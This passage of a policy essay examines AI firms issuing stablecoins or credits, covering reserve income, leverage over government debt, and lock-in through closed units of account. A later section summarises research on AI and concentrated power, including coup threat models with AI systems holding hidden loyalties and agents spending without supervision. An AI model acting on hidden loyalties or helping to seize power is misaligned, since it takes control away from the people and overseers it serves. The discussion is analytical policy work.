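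A right of appeal would require the firm to give a reason, have a person review the case and decide by a deadline. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users appealed each year and each case took half an hour, the firm would need about 330 full-time reviewers, which a large AI firm could easily afford. The bigger problem is that fraudsters could use a clear reason to avoid detection next time. American law also forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has reported them as suspicious, so some people would still get a vague answer.

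If customers can switch providers easily, competition protects them without anyone having to judge the case. Platforms have an incentive to make switching hard, since they profit from what Brunnermeier and colleagues call "exit costs". In Kenya, large mobile payment companies, including Safaricom and Orange, refused to connect their services until the government forced them to. Connecting services also creates a risk, because each company then relies on the others' fraud checks. Users of AI agents would also need to move their saved preferences and spending permissions, which may be harder than moving money.

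### Income from a reserve

If OpenAI launched a dollar coin and each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users kept 50 dollars in it, the reserve would hold 60 billion dollars. The Treasury sold three-month bills at 4.095 per cent on 19 October 2026, according to *美国财政部拍卖三个月期国债，得标利率4.095%，投标倍数2.77* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. At that rate the reserve would earn about 2.46 billion dollars a year before costs. At the late August rate of 3.715 per cent, it would earn about 2.23 billion, so the income would depend on interest rates that OpenAI does not control.

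This would make it the third-largest stablecoin, behind Tether's USDT, which had about 185 billion dollars in circulation at the start of 2026, and Circle's USDC, which averaged 73.3 billion in the third quarter. The reserve income would matter much less to OpenAI than to Circle, which depends on it. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue at more than 20 billion dollars at the end of 2025. The reserve's income would have been about 12 per cent of that. OpenAI's revenue has grown quickly since, and at 50 billion dollars the share would be about 5 per cent.

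The scenario is also generous, because it assumes every user would want the coin and could legally hold it. Fewer than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT. If 100 million people held $50 each, the reserve would be $5 billion and would earn about $205 million a year.

OpenAI could also earn the full 2.46 billion without issuing anything, by taking a 5 per cent commission on 41 dollars of purchases per user each year. PYMNTS's *Stablecoin Competition Moves From Issuing Tokens to Owning Distribution* (2026) similarly argues that companies that control the wallet or the relationship with shops may hold the most valuable position.

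The ban on paying interest keeps an issuer's reserve smaller, because the issuer cannot attract savings with a high rate, but it also lets the issuer keep the whole yield on that reserve. If OpenAI had to pay holders 3 per cent, the 60-billion-dollar reserve would leave it about 660 million dollars before costs instead of 2.46 billion.

Competition could have a similar effect if issuers and their partners offered rewards. In *Democratic Staff of the Senate Banking Committee Outline Critical Amendments*, a fact sheet from before the GENIUS Act passed, staff complained that Coinbase was already paying 4.1 per cent on USDC. They also thought an issuer could get round the ban by rewarding customers for filling in a survey. Paying such rewards would reduce an AI firm's income on each dollar but help its coin grow.

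Letting issuers pay interest openly would draw more deposits out of banks. Liang and Neiman think the most exposed are small community banks, a main source of credit for small businesses that larger banks do not serve. But they expect most of those businesses to find credit elsewhere, as they did when money market funds grew. A government could instead remove nearly all the income firms earn on their reserves by making them keep the reserves at the central bank for little or no interest, as China did. The firms would then have a stronger reason to charge fees or make money from their customers' data.

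### Leverage over the state

A company that owned a large part of a government's debt might threaten to stop buying it. A 60-billion-dollar reserve would be too small for that threat to worry the United States, which had more than 6 trillion dollars of treasury bills outstanding at the start of 2026. In one round in November, the U.S. Treasury offered investors 125 billion dollars of securities to replace maturing notes and bonds and raise new cash (*Quarterly Refunding Statement of Assistant Secretary for Financial Markets Hunter McMaster*, 2026).

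If the reserve held three-month bills that matured at an even pace, about $4.6 billion would come due each week. If the firm stopped buying, the Treasury would have to find other buyers for that amount. The GENIUS Act would also leave the firm few other places to put the money.

The stablecoin industry could have much more influence than any one firm. If it reached the $2 trillion that Bessent has predicted, it could hold about a quarter of the Treasury bills now outstanding. Liang and Neiman warn that strong demand from issuers would lead the Treasury to borrow for shorter periods, so its interest costs would vary more and it would have to refinance more often. The government would then be cautious about doing anything that might make holders redeem their coins.

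An AI firm is more likely to gain influence by becoming too important to fail. Its reserve would probably survive a run. If holders redeemed a quarter of the $60 billion in a week, the firm would need $15 billion. Maturing bills would provide $4.6 billion, and the firm would have to sell about $10 billion more, a small amount in a market of more than $6 trillion.

The weak point would be the service people use to hold and spend the coin. If trouble in the firm's AI business shut down its systems, people might be unable to pay rent or wages even though every coin had a dollar behind it. A wallet company that issues no coins could cause the same problem, as customers of Synapse's partner apps found in 2024. The government would have a strong reason to keep an AI firm that ran payments operating, and the firm, knowing this, could take more risks elsewhere. The firm might be in that position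 even without payments if public agencies already relied on its AI models.

Full reserves protect the holders, and the GENIUS Act gives them first claim on the reserve if the issuer goes bankrupt, but neither keeps the payment service running. To do that, a regulator could require the issuer to be able to operate without its parent, or to hand its accounts to another company. Brunnermeier (2020), in *Money in the Digital Age*, asked whether governments should force large technology firms to be "narrow banks", which hold only safe assets and make no loans. The drawback is that deposits that might have funded bank loans would mostly end up in government debt.

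A size limit deals with the problem more directly, but it works best if imposed before many people depend on the service. India has repeatedly postponed its limit on payment apps because many people already depend on them. A very low limit would stop a coin from becoming useful enough to compete with cards.

### A closed unit of account

A dollar bank deposit is not a separate currency under Brunnermeier and colleagues' definition, because the law obliges the bank to pay out dollars. Libra, as first designed, would have been a separate currency. The paper calls a network with its own form of money a "digital currency area". Such an area may have its own unit or use an official unit for money that works only inside the network. Alipay, the main example of the second kind, had 870 million users in 2019 and handled about 7 trillion dollars of payments a quarter, but users could not spend their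 Alipay balances through Tencent's network.

A central bank's power depends on the unit in which people write contracts. The Federal Reserve's interest rates affect a dollar loan even if the borrower never uses the Federal Reserve's money. If people took out loans and agreed wages in a platform's unit, the platform's owner would gain some of that power. Brunnermeier and colleagues expect the owner to use it for its own benefit. They add that the owner could refuse every other currency on its platform unless the government stepped in.

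An AI firm that wanted to issue money would most obviously start with its usage credits. Suppose companies held $10 billion worth of credits and used them to pay one another for work done by AI agents. If the firm then cut the computing each credit buys by a fifth, holders would lose $2 billion, and the firm would owe that much less computing. A supplier who had agreed to be paid in credits next month would lose too.

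A 2021 BIS paper warned that technology firms' closed systems could fragment the monetary system, according to BusinessLIVE's *Watchdogs need to stay on the heels of Big Tech* (2021). So far, though, even the strongest platforms have kept official units of account. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest that a firm might struggle to impose its own unit because software can convert prices instantly, letting people keep thinking in dollars whatever unit the platform uses.

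Redemption at par would prevent the abuse, because the firm cannot make a credit worth 80 cents if anyone can exchange it for a dollar on demand. But the firm would then have to keep a reserve against every credit and stop selling credits at a discount, since a customer who bought 100 dollars of credit for 90 could redeem it and keep the difference. Applying the rule to all prepaid credit would therefore raise the cost of ordinary gift cards and bulk purchases. A rule that applied only once holders could transfer credits to one another would avoid most of that increase.

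Redemption in dollars would not protect other countries' currencies. Brunnermeier and colleagues think that even a country with a stable currency could gradually adopt a platform's money if its citizens often dealt with the platform's users. Cong and Mayer (2025) argue in *Strategic Digitization in Currency and Payment Competition* that governments slow to modernise their own money give private digital money time to become dominant. On this view, a good public payment system such as Brazil's is also a check, though taxpayers or banks have to pay for it before anyone knows whether a private rival will appear.

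### Money in arguments about AI and concentrated power

Much recent writing on AI and power deals with money only indirectly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system or group seizing it. The economy now serves people fairly well because they earn money by working and choose how to spend it. In the United States, wages and other pay have long made up about 60 per cent of national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI does most of the work, money will stop flowing mainly to workers, and companies will have less reason to make what people want. The owners of AI could also use their wealth to influence politics, which would make the change harder to reverse.

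Kulveit and colleagues focus on who receives money and who decides how to spend it. They do not argue that AI firms will gain power by issuing it, so applying their argument to stablecoins extends it. The argument applies more directly to payments made by AI agents. Someone who lets an agent do the weekly shopping still pays the bill but makes fewer of the choices, and the firm that steers the agent makes more of them. This shift is much the same whether the agent pays with a card or with the firm's own coin.

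Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision. Payment companies would be well placed to measure this, because their records could show whether a person approved a purchase or an agent made it under a general permission. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest limiting AI systems' ownership of assets, but expect companies to look for ways around such limits if complying means giving up valuable business.

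Their argument depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. Steering and refusal of service don't require further progress, since a firm could do both with today's agents.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) focus more on a small group deliberately taking power. They describe three dangers: AI workers that obey only one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the most capable systems. Their main examples involve military robots, hacking and political strategy.

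Davidson and colleagues come closest to discussing money in a footnote about a path they call "outgrowing the state", which they leave out of their analysis. An AI company with a lasting monopoly might earn trillions of dollars, reinvest them and grow faster than the rest of the economy. It could eventually buy most of a country's resources without breaking the law. They make no claim about how likely this is. They also note that competition lawsuits often take years, and that American law allows a monopoly if the company has not behaved anti-competitively.

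Issuing money would barely help with this plan, since the 2.46 billion dollars in the reserve scenario is about a quarter of one per cent of a trillion. Control over payments might matter more during a coup, because the plotters could block opponents' accounts and stop money reaching strikers. This point, too, goes beyond the report. But a head of state who controlled the police could order ordinary banks to do the same, so a private firm's payment system would be most useful to plotters inside the firm.

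### The case for letting AI firms issue money

A few firms already dominate payments, so a new entrant could reduce their power. At Stripe's standard rate, a shop pays 3.78 dollars in fees when a customer buys 120-dollar shoes with a card. A coin that moved cheaply between wallets could save the shop most of that, and Visa and Mastercard might have to lower their fees to compete. ChatGPT Wallet runs on the card networks, so it does not put this pressure on them. A firm with its own coin would have more reason to bypass them. Technology firms have also reached people whom banks had neglected, such as Mercado Libre's small sellers.

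The BIS had doubts about this argument. A new company usually makes a market more competitive, but a platform can bring its existing users with it and quickly become dominant. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe how a platform offers discounts to people who pay with its money, as Alipay did with large shopping chains, and how those discounts may disappear once people can no longer do without it. Card networks might then be weaker, but shops would depend on a company that also decided which shops customers saw.

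Users can protect themselves by holding several wallets. Brunnermeier and colleagues expected digital money to make switching so easy that people could keep their savings in one currency and convert them just before paying in another. AI agents could help by comparing fees and exchange rates for every purchase. This is a strong reason to doubt that an issuer could trap people in a bad coin, but a weaker reason to doubt that an AI firm could keep them tied to its agent. Indians can switch payment apps easily, yet two apps still dominate the market. An assistant that has learned a user's habits over several years would be harder to leave than a payment app.

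The best argument for allowing AI firms to issue money is that it would make them easier for governments to control. According to Santander's summary of a BIS report, technology firms must either get licences for regulated financial services or offer them with partners that meet the requirements. An issuer would have to let examiners inspect its reserve each month and keep its assets with institutions that obey court orders. A listed firm would also need the votes of three officials before it could start. Pressure on partner companies was enough to stop Libra and to halt WhatsApp's payments in Brazil for nine months. Regulators have no comparably simple way to change how an AI agent ranks shops.

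This control has limits, though. The same BIS report observed that regulators tend to supervise individual companies and activities, and may miss risks that arise from links within a large group. Regulators could shut down a coin and still have no say over the parent's AI models. Their threat to shut it down would also become less believable as more people used it. Foreign governments would have even less control, because the licence and most of the reserve would be in the United States.

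Kulveit and colleagues warn that using the state to restrain companies makes people more dependent on the state, which may also stop serving them. In February 2022, the Canadian government used emergency powers to have banks freeze more than 200 accounts linked to protests in Ottawa without a court order. A federal judge later found the use of those powers unreasonable. An AI firm that issued money could be given the same kind of order and could carry it out on every wallet that held its coin.
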